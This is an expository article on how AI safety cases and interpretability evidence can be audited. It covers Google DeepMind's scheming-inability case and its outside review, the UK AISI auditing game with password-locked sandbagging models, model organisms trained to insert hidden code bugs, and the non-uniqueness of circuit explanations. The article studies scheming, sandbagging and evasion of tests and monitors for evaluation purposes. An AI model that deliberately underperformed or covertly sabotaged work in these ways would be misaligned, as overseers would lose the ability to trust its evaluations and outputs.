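The April assessment also rested on the claim that Anthropic would probably have noticed if Mythos Preview were coherently misaligned. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has questioned this claim, though it accepts that such assessments are not yet critical because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. The best available evidence is Anthropic's record with model organisms, which tests the audit as a whole and not the internal tools separately. In the exercises up to February, auditors or their automated tools caught 15 of 18 flawed models. In the latest exercise they missed the only model, which Anthropic had trained to introduce bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's deployment monitoring did detect the bugs. The combined recall of 15 out of 19 is respectable,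 but the 19 are not a fair sample of what might go wrong with Mythos Preview. Most were weaker models, and in only one of the earlier exercises had the researchers worked extensively to make the flaw hard to find.

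## Google DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme, and its outside review

In its sketch, Anthropic tried to show that a capable model does not intend harm. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued instead, in their 2025 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not covertly cause severe harm, whatever its goals were. Outside reviewers questioned this argument in April 2026. Because all of its evidence comes from the model's behaviour, an auditor would ask the same questions before adding any evidence from the model's internal representations to the case.

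### The argument from inability

Scheming means pursuing, covertly and strategically, goals that the developer did not intend. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, had sketched an argument from inability a year earlier. They split the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(harm follows, if it does).

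The middle factor depends on the model's goals, and Balesni and colleagues thought the science of alignment was too young to make this factor a core argument. If the first factor is close to zero, the developer can assume the worst about the middle one. But Balesni and colleagues also wrote that the leading models were "on the verge" of gaining the necessary reasoning ability, so they did not expect this argument to work for long.

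Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough of at least one. Situational awareness here means that a model knows what it is and where it is running, and can use that knowledge. Google DeepMind assumes the model would need only basic situational awareness, but would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It bases the stealth threshold on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to match them.

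The developers wrote five tests of stealth, such as covering up the traces of a forbidden action, and eleven of situational awareness. In a typical awareness test, the model works as an agent on a Linux computer and can finish its task only if it notices and changes a configuration file setting that limits it.

If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it, which seems to give the developer a margin for error. As with the three arguments Anthropic planned for Claude Opus 4, this margin exists only if the errors are independent. A model that did badly on purpose would fail both sets of tests, and the margin would disappear.

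### What the outside reviewers asked for

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0 to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved. The reviewers praised the company for publishing the argument and the tests, and for listing some of the defeaters itself. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or meant it as research. They judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was meant as research.

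The main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The case did not define severe harm, and the claim as worded also covered harm that involves no scheming. The reviewers had to supply their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also found no precise definition of "basic situational awareness" or "top human-level stealth".

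Internal evidence would have the same problem, because somebody has to label examples of situational awareness to train a probe for it. Google DeepMind's account of the concept includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts towards a goal, and seeking out new ones. A probe trained only on examples of knowing facts could get a perfect score without showing whether the model uses them. The auditor therefore needs to know the definition behind the labels to interpret the score.

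The reviewers also asked which system the case was about. The tests mainly covered the language model by itself, whereas a model at work inside Google would come with instructions, memory, tools, permissions and monitors. The reviewers described such a system as having eleven components and concluded that the tests examined one. The other ten could supply what the model lacks. For example, a project's documentation might tell an agent which of its actions are logged. An analyst who searches the model alone for this knowledge will correctly find none, but the agent will have it as soon as it opens the file. Analysts therefore need to state the scope of an internal reading, including the version of the model and the instructions, memory and tools it had when they recorded the activations.

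### When the evidence expires

Google DeepMind expected its case to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie this period to anything measurable. The reviewers objected that the company would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities the case depends on. A model is more useful if it can plan, understand what users know and understand its own situation. The reviewers wanted the case to state which changes in the model or its use would make the case invalid.

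Later results suggest this worry was reasonable. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini models misbehaved about 2 to 3 per cent of the time in simulated work scenarios, and that Gemini 3 models produced noticeably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. These results show what the models tend to do rather than the limits of what they can do, but an auditor would want to know them before reusing a case written for Gemini 2.5.

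Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google reassesses a modified model already in external use if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This rule makes sense for behavioural tests of capability, but it would be too loose for internal readings. Further training can make a probe inaccurate without changing any benchmark score, and the rule would not then trigger a reassessment. A safety case should stop relying on an internal reading whenever the weights change, until somebody has checked the reading on the new version.

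Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also indicates how Google may justify accepting risk when it can no longer argue that a model is unable to scheme. The September 2025 version treated its misalignment levels as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting risk. The April version tracks a level for stealth and situational awareness. If a model reaches that level, Google can still accept the risk on the grounds that its safeguards are sufficient, or that the model is very unlikely to have the necessary propensities. The second ground is a claim about what the model is disposed to do, so it faces the same difficulties as Anthropic's sketch.

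### Whether severe harm requires stealth

The reviewers looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million.

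Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, and both events were accidents, so neither is an example of scheming. CrowdStrike still seems a good counter-example to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If an honest mistake can pass a company's checks and do that much damage, sabotage that looks like a mistake could probably pass them too, and might not require the stealth of the most skilled human saboteurs. Internal evidence can't fix this part of the argument, because an auditor with a perfect measurement of Gemini's stealth would still be comparing it with the wrong stealth threshold.

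The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably do what the tests measure, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on the configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the awareness tests because it gave up early or used its tools badly. Or it could understand its situation and choose not to act on it, which a test that records only actions could not distinguish from a lack of understanding.

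Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more generally, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that AI safety cases rest on developers not finding problems at the end of development. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the safety argument. They also criticise an earlier safety case about hacking ability for attaching evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. The reviewers found the same gap in Google DeepMind's case.

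Their criticism points to a kind of evidence that test scores can't provide. One piece of evidence in their example safety case is that the developer filtered information about chemical and biological weapons out of the training data. The model cannot fake the record of its training data, so if the chemistry assistant's developer filtered out information about nerve agents, the auditor has a reason to expect the assistant to lack it that doesn't depend on how hard the assistant tried in a test. This evidence isn't conclusive, because filters miss things and the assistant could still read a paper that a student gives it.

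### What an internal reading could add

The reviewers listed the lack of interpretability methods among the case's weaknesses, because the claim concerns abilities inside the model and the tests observe only behaviour. Even if the developer looked for those abilities directly, neither finding them nor failing to find them would settle whether the model can scheme.

Suppose an analyst can tell from the chemistry assistant's activations which of two reactions would yield a nerve agent. The assistant may still be unable to act on that information. Later layers may not use it, as they did not use unit C, or the assistant may fail partway through a twenty-step synthesis. In their clinical study, Basu and colleagues found such a gap between the information a model encodes and what it can act on. To show that a model can use the information it encodes, evaluators have to get it to do so.

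A failed search is even harder to interpret. The analyst may have looked in the wrong layer, or looked for a single direction when the model stores the information in some other form. There may also be no separate "stealth" to find, because a model could put together a cover-up from ordinary skills such as planning and predicting what a reader will notice. It could also work out the missing piece in its written reasoning, or get it from a document. As with the silent monitor in Anthropic's sketch, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless its recall is known. A proof covering every possible input would avoid this problem, but researchers have such proofs only for very small networks.

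Internal evidence could more plausibly help an auditor judge whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it was sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. The test result would be the same either way. Google DeepMind listed sandbagging among the defeaters of its own case but, according to the reviewers, took no steps to rule it out. The reviewers also found the reasoning circular, because a model with some situational awareness could deliberately do badly on tests of situational awareness, so trusting those tests assumes part of what they are supposed to show. Google's later *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

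Let *r* be the recall of a sandbagging detector and *f* its false-alarm rate. If the model fails a test and the detector does not fire, the odds that the model was sandbagging are multiplied by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). With a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, this factor is about 0.22, so odds of one to four fall to one to eighteen. With both rates at 0.5, the factor is 1 and the odds do not change.

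### The UK auditing game on sandbagging

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested such detectors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Unless the input contained a password, a model called Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and one called Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The password let the researchers confirm that both models could do these tasks. The other three models were harmless, although two had odd habits such as overusing double negatives.

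A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. It had 160 person-hours without training the models, then another 80 when it could train them. The rules barred the red team from training its models against internal detectors, so those detectors might do worse if an opponent did so.

After the first phase, the blue team was right about only one model, Oak. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90 per cent for all three harmless models and was wrongly confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules rewarded extreme figures. One of the harmless models was a copy of the small model the team was using as its trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. After the second phase, the team was right about two of the five models. The table includes tests that the researchers ran after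 the game, when they knew the answers.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicion | Frequent false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Little improvement | Most improvement, but no clear separation | Often improved as much as the sandbaggers |
| Deception probes | Raised scores on many tasks | No usable signal | Some false alarms |
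| Training on one correct example | Full ability restored | Full ability restored, after the game | Sometimes improved too |

The probes were arguably the best method of the first phase. The team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, then trained the probes on activations recorded while the model processed true and false statements. Cedar's scores were high on many tasks, and the researchers later confirmed that the scores were lower when the password was supplied. The blue team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had trusted the probe scores.

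Double negatives set off the probe on a harmless model, which is a failure of construct validity. Another harmless model looked deceptive when the team compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when the team used a larger and more varied set. The team stopped relying on one probe because its score did not rise when they told Oak to underperform. An auditor should ask for this kind of check, which is easy to run, although a probe that passes it may still miss sandbagging that the model was not told to do.

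After the game, the researchers tried probes trained on sandbagging, which did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak. They also applied sparse autoencoders to both sandbagging models and found some suspicious features. One, labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, was relatively more active in Cedar during tests than in ordinary chat, but how strongly it activated was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging. In the original model, from which the red team had made Cedar and Oak, the feature most active during tests was about refusing unethical requests, even though the model refused nothing. A blue team could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

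### Training as a way to reveal ability

In the second phase, the blue team trained each model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task. Cedar's scores rose above those it reached with the password, and the team correctly identified it as sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges. When the researchers did so later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from the password, so the training had done more than remove the sandbagging. Training also raised one harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, which kept the blue team wrongly suspicious of that model.

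The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the work, concludes that this kind of training is reliable for eliminating sandbagging but less so for detecting it. Elimination matters most for a claim that a model lacks an ability, because failure after training on a correct example is much better evidence of inability than failure without that training. If the model succeeds after training, the auditor may not know whether training revealed the ability or taught it, but a developer can hardly claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability when one example is enough for the model to show it. Detection matters more for claims about the model's intentions because, as the institute points out, sandbagging might be a sign of other deception.

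The evidence for the method is still thin. It worked on both sandbagging models in the main game, but a method that works only 22 per cent of the time would succeed on both about one time in twenty. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons, since those models might resist the training.

The example also has to come from the right task. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score, although training Cedar on science questions raised its hacking score by 17 points. An auditor applying the method to Google DeepMind's case would therefore need correct demonstrations of the stealth tests, and would have to train a copy of Gemini to hide what it has done. Outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model.

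## Small networks whose explanations can be checked exhaustively

For a network with fewer than ten units, a computer can list every explanation that passes a given set of tests. Researchers who did this found that many incompatible explanations pass. Passing the tests therefore did not show that an explanation was unique, a property missing from all the published lists of criteria. An auditor can test an explanation of Gemini or Claude in the same way, but can't list all the others that would also pass.

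### Two correct accounts of one network

Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two yes-or-no inputs, A and B, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. At least two formulas compute it:

- the not-both formula: (A or B) and not (A and B)
- the only-one formula: (A and not B) or (B and not A)

They return the same output for all four inputs, so nobody can tell from a network's outputs which of them it follows. To look further, researchers use interchange intervention accuracy. The analyst picks a value that the formula computes along the way, such as "A and B", and the unit that supposedly holds it. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the unit's activation. Then they run it on another input, the base, with the recorded activation inserted, and make the same swap in the formula. The score is

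accuracy = (pairs of base and source for which network and formula give the same output after the swap) ÷ (all pairs).

A hand-built network with two hidden layers is enough to see what a perfect score establishes. Units U, V and W in the first hidden layer feed units X and Y in the second.

| A | B | U: A and not B | V: B and not A | W: A and B | X: U or V or W | Y: W, and neither U nor V | Output: X and not Y |
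|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an analyst places "A and B" at Y, with A = B = 1 as the base and A = B = 0 as the source. In the not-both formula, "A or B" stays 1 and "A and B" becomes 0, so the output becomes 1. In the network, X stays 1 and Y becomes 0, so the output is also 1, although the network returns 0 for the base input without the swap. The network and formula match on all sixteen pairs of base and source inputs, and they also match when the analyst swaps "A or B" at X, so the not-both formula scores 100 per cent.

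The only-one formula also matches the network, with "A and not B" assigned to U and "B and not A" assigned to V. As the formula predicts, the output is 1 whenever U or V is on, regardless of W.

Two analysts could each report one of these accounts, and both would be right that the output depends on A. They would disagree about whether the network computes "A and B" on the way to its answer, because only the not-both formula contains that value. Each account is right about one layer, and each analyst would correctly predict how the units they studied behave. But neither account is complete, so an auditor who relied on the only-one account alone could wrongly conclude that the network never computes "A and B".

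Unit W equals "A and B" on every input but, like unit C in the chemistry assistant, has no effect on the output. If an analyst assigns "A and B" to W instead of Y, the network and the formula still agree on 11 of the 16 pairs, a score of 69 per cent. An auditor should therefore compare such a score with what an inert unit would score.

### How many explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched by computer for explanations of it in two ways. First, they tested every circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways to assign a logic gate to every unit that were consistent with the units' activations. Second, they took two candidate formulas and looked for groups of units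 that could be matched to each formula's intermediate values with a score of 100 per cent on interchange interventions.

No stage of the analysis produced a unique explanation. The network contained 85 perfect circuits, and each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all. Both formulas aligned perfectly with the computation, in 159 different places between them, so even an analyst who knew the formula could not say where the network computed it.

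Some of these differences are harmless. Méloux and colleagues print 24 readings of one circuit in a similar network, and two of them differ only in what the output unit would do if both units feeding it were off, which never happens. But other readings differ in substance. The same unit computes "not both A and B" in one reading and "neither A nor B" in another. Both fit because the analyst chooses the threshold between activations that count as 0 and activations that count as 1.

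Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect placements for formulas from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once had fewer explanations per function, at least up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. This gives some hope for large models, which perform many tasks. But in a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

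In the XOR experiments, an auditor could not have settled on one explanation by choosing the simplest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example of why "simplest" is ambiguous. The network combines six components by XOR, and its output always equals one of its inputs, x₂. One component passes x₂ through, so it is a complete circuit by itself. Two others compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, which also combine to give x₂, and this circuit fails if either is removed. An analyst who starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time gets stuck at five components, because removing any one of those five changes the output.

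### When the map does the work

Each value in the hand-built network sits in a single unit, but in a language model a value is usually spread over many units, so researchers train a map that rearranges the activations before the swap. Most restrict it to a linear map, roughly a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens without that restriction.

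They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a perfect map then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that every input produces a distinct pattern of activations in every layer, and that every layer has some pattern that leads to each possible output. If every input produces a distinct pattern, a complex enough map can recover the input from the activations and compute any value used in the algorithm. After a swap, it can produce a pattern of activations that leads to the output the algorithm would give. The analyst then finds the algorithm in the network because the map itself computes it.

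The theorem proves that such maps exist, but not that training would find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried training maps on Pythia, a family of small open language models, using a popular test called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a non-linear map, the researchers got an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes a network that can solve the task. One of the larger models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of the model's training.

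These results suggest two controls an auditor could ask for. One is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model and report that score next to the trained model's. The other is to test the map on data that wasn't used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorised the names.

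Restricting the map to linear functions helps. In the Pythia experiment, scores from linear maps roughly followed the model's actual ability. The restriction also has some empirical support, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pre-trained large language model. But if a model stores a value non-linearly, a linear map will miss it. Linear maps can also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the analyst was looking for. In one case, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

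### Three rungs of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use terms from causal inference to describe what evidence like this can establish. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly, such as the change in a model's refusal rate when a layer is altered. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same and can be distinguished only with a magnet. The not-both and only-one formulas are in the same class when only outputs are observed, and in the hand-built network they remain so after every interchange test. An estimand is identifiable if every hypothesis in the class gives it the same value.

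They then sort evidence onto three rungs, a scheme they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is refusal.

Association is the weakest kind of evidence. If a researcher finds that certain activations in a layer occur together with refusal, this supports the claim that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. The probe on unit C in the chemistry assistant, which detected long messages, provided this kind of evidence.

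When a researcher intervenes on a model's activations and the refusal rate changes, the result supports the claim that those activations affect refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't establish that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusal).

The top rung is the counterfactual, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past refusal. Finding that change supports a claim about that prompt, but extending the claim to other prompts requires a model of how the network's parts depend on each other. Joshi and colleagues think safety work often needs counterfactual evidence, for instance to decide whether an output would have been harmful without an intervention, but they concede that such evidence is exceptionally hard to get.

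Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The figure depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely.

### The same problem in language models

This problem matters to auditors because it also occurs outside toy networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for competing circuits in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, using the test in which the model names a recipient. After finding one circuit that did the task, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Each circuit used about 4 per cent of the model's connections and got every example right, but the two shared only 96 of their combined 2,351 connections. When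 the researchers deleted either circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Two competent analysts could therefore report different circuits and each describe theirs as both sufficient and necessary.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for the task in normal operation. The deletion result makes this less certain. Deleting one circuit leaves 93 per cent of the other in place, yet the model fails. Unless the model depends mainly on the 96 connections the circuits share, each circuit seems to succeed only when nearly everything else is switched off. The search may therefore have found what parts of GPT-2 can do in isolation rather than what they do in normal operation.

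*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The model Qwen3-32B answered a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", the main character. Removing 18 random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz wanted to know how many of the neurons in such a group are needed, and whether other neurons would work equally well.

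Yavuz used three smaller models and questions of the same two-step form, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and gave them the activations they have on the intermediate question, in this case "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset.

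| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching all 12 neurons makes the model prefer the intermediate answer | 10 of 11 questions | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Patching 12 random neurons does so | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that is enough | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Two subsets with no neuron in common are each enough | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

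The bottom row leaves out questions on which even the full group failed. Rival subsets were more common when the model only narrowly preferred the right answer. They existed for 13 of those 15 questions, and for 4 of the 13 on which its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so this pattern still needs to be checked. The sample is also small, and the search covered only subsets of the 12 chosen neurons, so there could be further alternatives that involve other neurons.

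Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that comparing chosen neurons with random ones is not enough to establish that the chosen neurons form a "capital cities" circuit. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. The effect also carried over to rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, the answer hardly changed, because the activations were nearly the same whatever the question was. The model depended on this constant signal, but Yavuz found no sign that it contained information about particular capitals.

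### Does an auditor need the only explanation?

An auditor usually doesn't need to choose between the explanations that pass the tests. The safety claim must hold under all of them, and it can do so even when they disagree about almost everything else. Suppose A stands for a password in the prompt, like the one that switched off sandbagging in the UK auditing game. An auditor who wants to know whether the password affects the output gets the same answer from the not-both formula and the only-one formula.

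Méloux and colleagues consider a similar position, that explanations only have to predict and control behaviour. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying things but make identical predictions. Joshi and colleagues add that different uses require different degrees of uniqueness. Classifying activations works with any version of the representation in which a flat boundary still separates the categories. Steering a concept may only require finding the right group of dimensions, while editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual element.

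Joshi and colleagues still object to relying on whatever works. Edits to a model's knowledge can disappear when somebody paraphrases the question, and probes fail on unfamiliar data. They argue that nobody can say when a method will stop working unless they know why it works. They are right about the failures, but fixing them doesn't require a unique explanation. In the chemistry assistant example, "it refuses because the request names a nerve agent" and "it refuses because the request is long" both fit the 3,000 test requests, which were all long. They make different predictions about a short request for a nerve agent, which is the case the auditor cares about. One afternoon of testing with short requests would rule out at least one of them. Plenty of other explanations would still fit the results, but the auditor could ignore their differences as long as they all predicted refusal.

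So if two surviving explanations disagree about the safety claim, the next test should use an input or intervention that separates them. Nobody can list all the surviving explanations of a large model, but an auditor could have somebody search for them. Chen and colleagues' search rewarded circuits that differed from the last one found. An auditor's search could instead reward explanations that pass every test but imply that the safety claim is false. Any such explanation would be a defeater, and failing to find one would be reassuring only to the extent that the search was good.

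This approach works badly for claims of absence. If an explanation with no hidden goal passes all the tests, it will still pass after adding a mechanism that pursues a hidden goal but stays inactive on every tested input. The claim "this model has no hidden goal" therefore can't hold under all the surviving explanations unless the tests include inputs that would activate such a mechanism or the analysis accounts for the entire network.

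### Proofs that account for the whole network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to account for an entire network and used their understanding of it to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. In a proof, unlike in an ordinary ablation test, researchers have to assume that the parts they can't explain take whatever values would reduce accuracy the most. This is the strictest form of completeness, since anything the explanation leaves out lowers the bound.

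Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers (the type of network behind language models) to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The researchers found that the models attend much more to larger numbers, copy whatever they attend to, and are hardly affected by the order of the numbers. They then wrote 102 proof strategies that used this understanding to different degrees.

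| Proof strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers, and assume the worst order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together, and assume the worst one | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
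| One of the crudest simplifications | 2 million | 0.0003% |

A shorter proof generally gives a weaker guarantee. Checking every input requires no understanding of the model, but it is impossible in practice for a language model, which has too many possible inputs. The proof in the second row takes about four million times less computation, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. It works because the researchers showed that if a model is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on the more complicated ones built from the same numbers.

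Even a five-point gap between guaranteed and true accuracy can matter to an auditor. Of about 16.8 million possible inputs, the 95.3 per cent guarantee allows errors on nearly 790,000, while the model actually gets about 13,000 wrong. An average of this kind also gives very little information about a fault that appears once in a million inputs.

A proof can lose accuracy when two parts of the calculation depend on the same number and the proof takes the worst case for each part separately. The resulting bound may combine a value of 5 in one part with a value of 60 in the other, which can't happen. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss with the technique missing from the fourth row. They moved whatever depends mainly on the shared number into one part, and the guarantee doubled.

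The proofs also do not require anyone to trust the explanation. The researchers prove once that their procedure never overstates the accuracy of any model of this type. A wrong explanation lowers the accuracy they can guarantee, but the guarantee still holds. Two analysts with rival explanations could both produce valid proofs, and the auditor could use the higher guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation by how tight a bound it gives and how little calculation the proof needs.

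Unexplained error stops the method from scaling. Gross and colleagues simplified the table that determines where a model attends, and the error was small. That table is the product of several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

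Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) contains a formula for how the bound grows from layer to layer. If a layer can magnify an incoming error by a factor *K*, and the explanation of that layer adds a new error *d*, then

error bound after this layer = *K* × (error bound after the previous layer) + *d*.

With *K* = 2 and *d* = 0.01, the bound after thirty layers is more than ten million. Most of the errors might cancel in practice, but a proof can rely on this only if somebody can show why. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst one, which would give up part of what makes a proof attractive to an auditor.

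A proof also needs an exact statement of what the model should do. "Return the largest number" is one, but nobody has written a comparably exact definition of helping someone make a nerve agent.

Later work has made the proofs easier to produce but has not extended them to a whole language model. One bottleneck was writing each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, from June 2026, describes how to generate a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for many layers. In a small model that writes children's stories, the resulting bounds were informative for individual layers but not for the model as a whole.

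Other researchers prove only that an explanation stays faithful when the input changes slightly. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in image classifiers that provably match the full network for every small change to an image within a stated range. Circuits that the usual methods had found from samples stopped matching the network after tiny changes.

In September, Ladner and Althoff applied similar tools to sparse autoencoders for language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). In their opening example, an auditor sees features about cultivating a pathogen and blocks the request. When one word is replaced with a synonym, the dominant features are about workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through. For GPT-2, they proved, one layer at a time, a limit on the gap between the autoencoder's reconstruction and the real activations across whole sets of synonyms.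 Retraining the autoencoder with the proof in mind cut that limit by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of the twenty strongest features were guaranteed to survive a change of synonyms. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21 per cent of the paraphrases that replaced a single word.

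## An explanation of GPT-2 small filed as regulatory evidence

Nobody can yet prove that an explanation of a whole language model is correct, so a regulator who asks how a model works will get an account that researchers have only tested. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines how such an account would fare in the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. It tests whether two competent analysts would write the same thing if they studied the same model with the same software and each picked reasonable settings. Mahale used GPT-2 small, which no provider has to document under the Act, but which contains the most studied circuit in any language model.

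### What the documentation has to contain

The duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page illustrates with software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Under Article 11, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, the provider must draw up the documentation before the system goes on the market, and authorities must be able to use it to assess whether the system complies. Article 18, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, then requires the provider to keep it available to the authorities for ten years. "Filing" an explanation therefore means including it in documentation that an authority may ask to see.

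According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, a provider's technical documentation must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the technical measures that help users interpret the system's outputs. The annex doesn't mention circuit analysis or any other analysis of a model's internals, so a provider may be able to comply without one.

The people the system affects have a separate right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, an applicant rejected based on a CV sorter's output could ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. The employer owes the explanation but would probably need the provider's help to write it.

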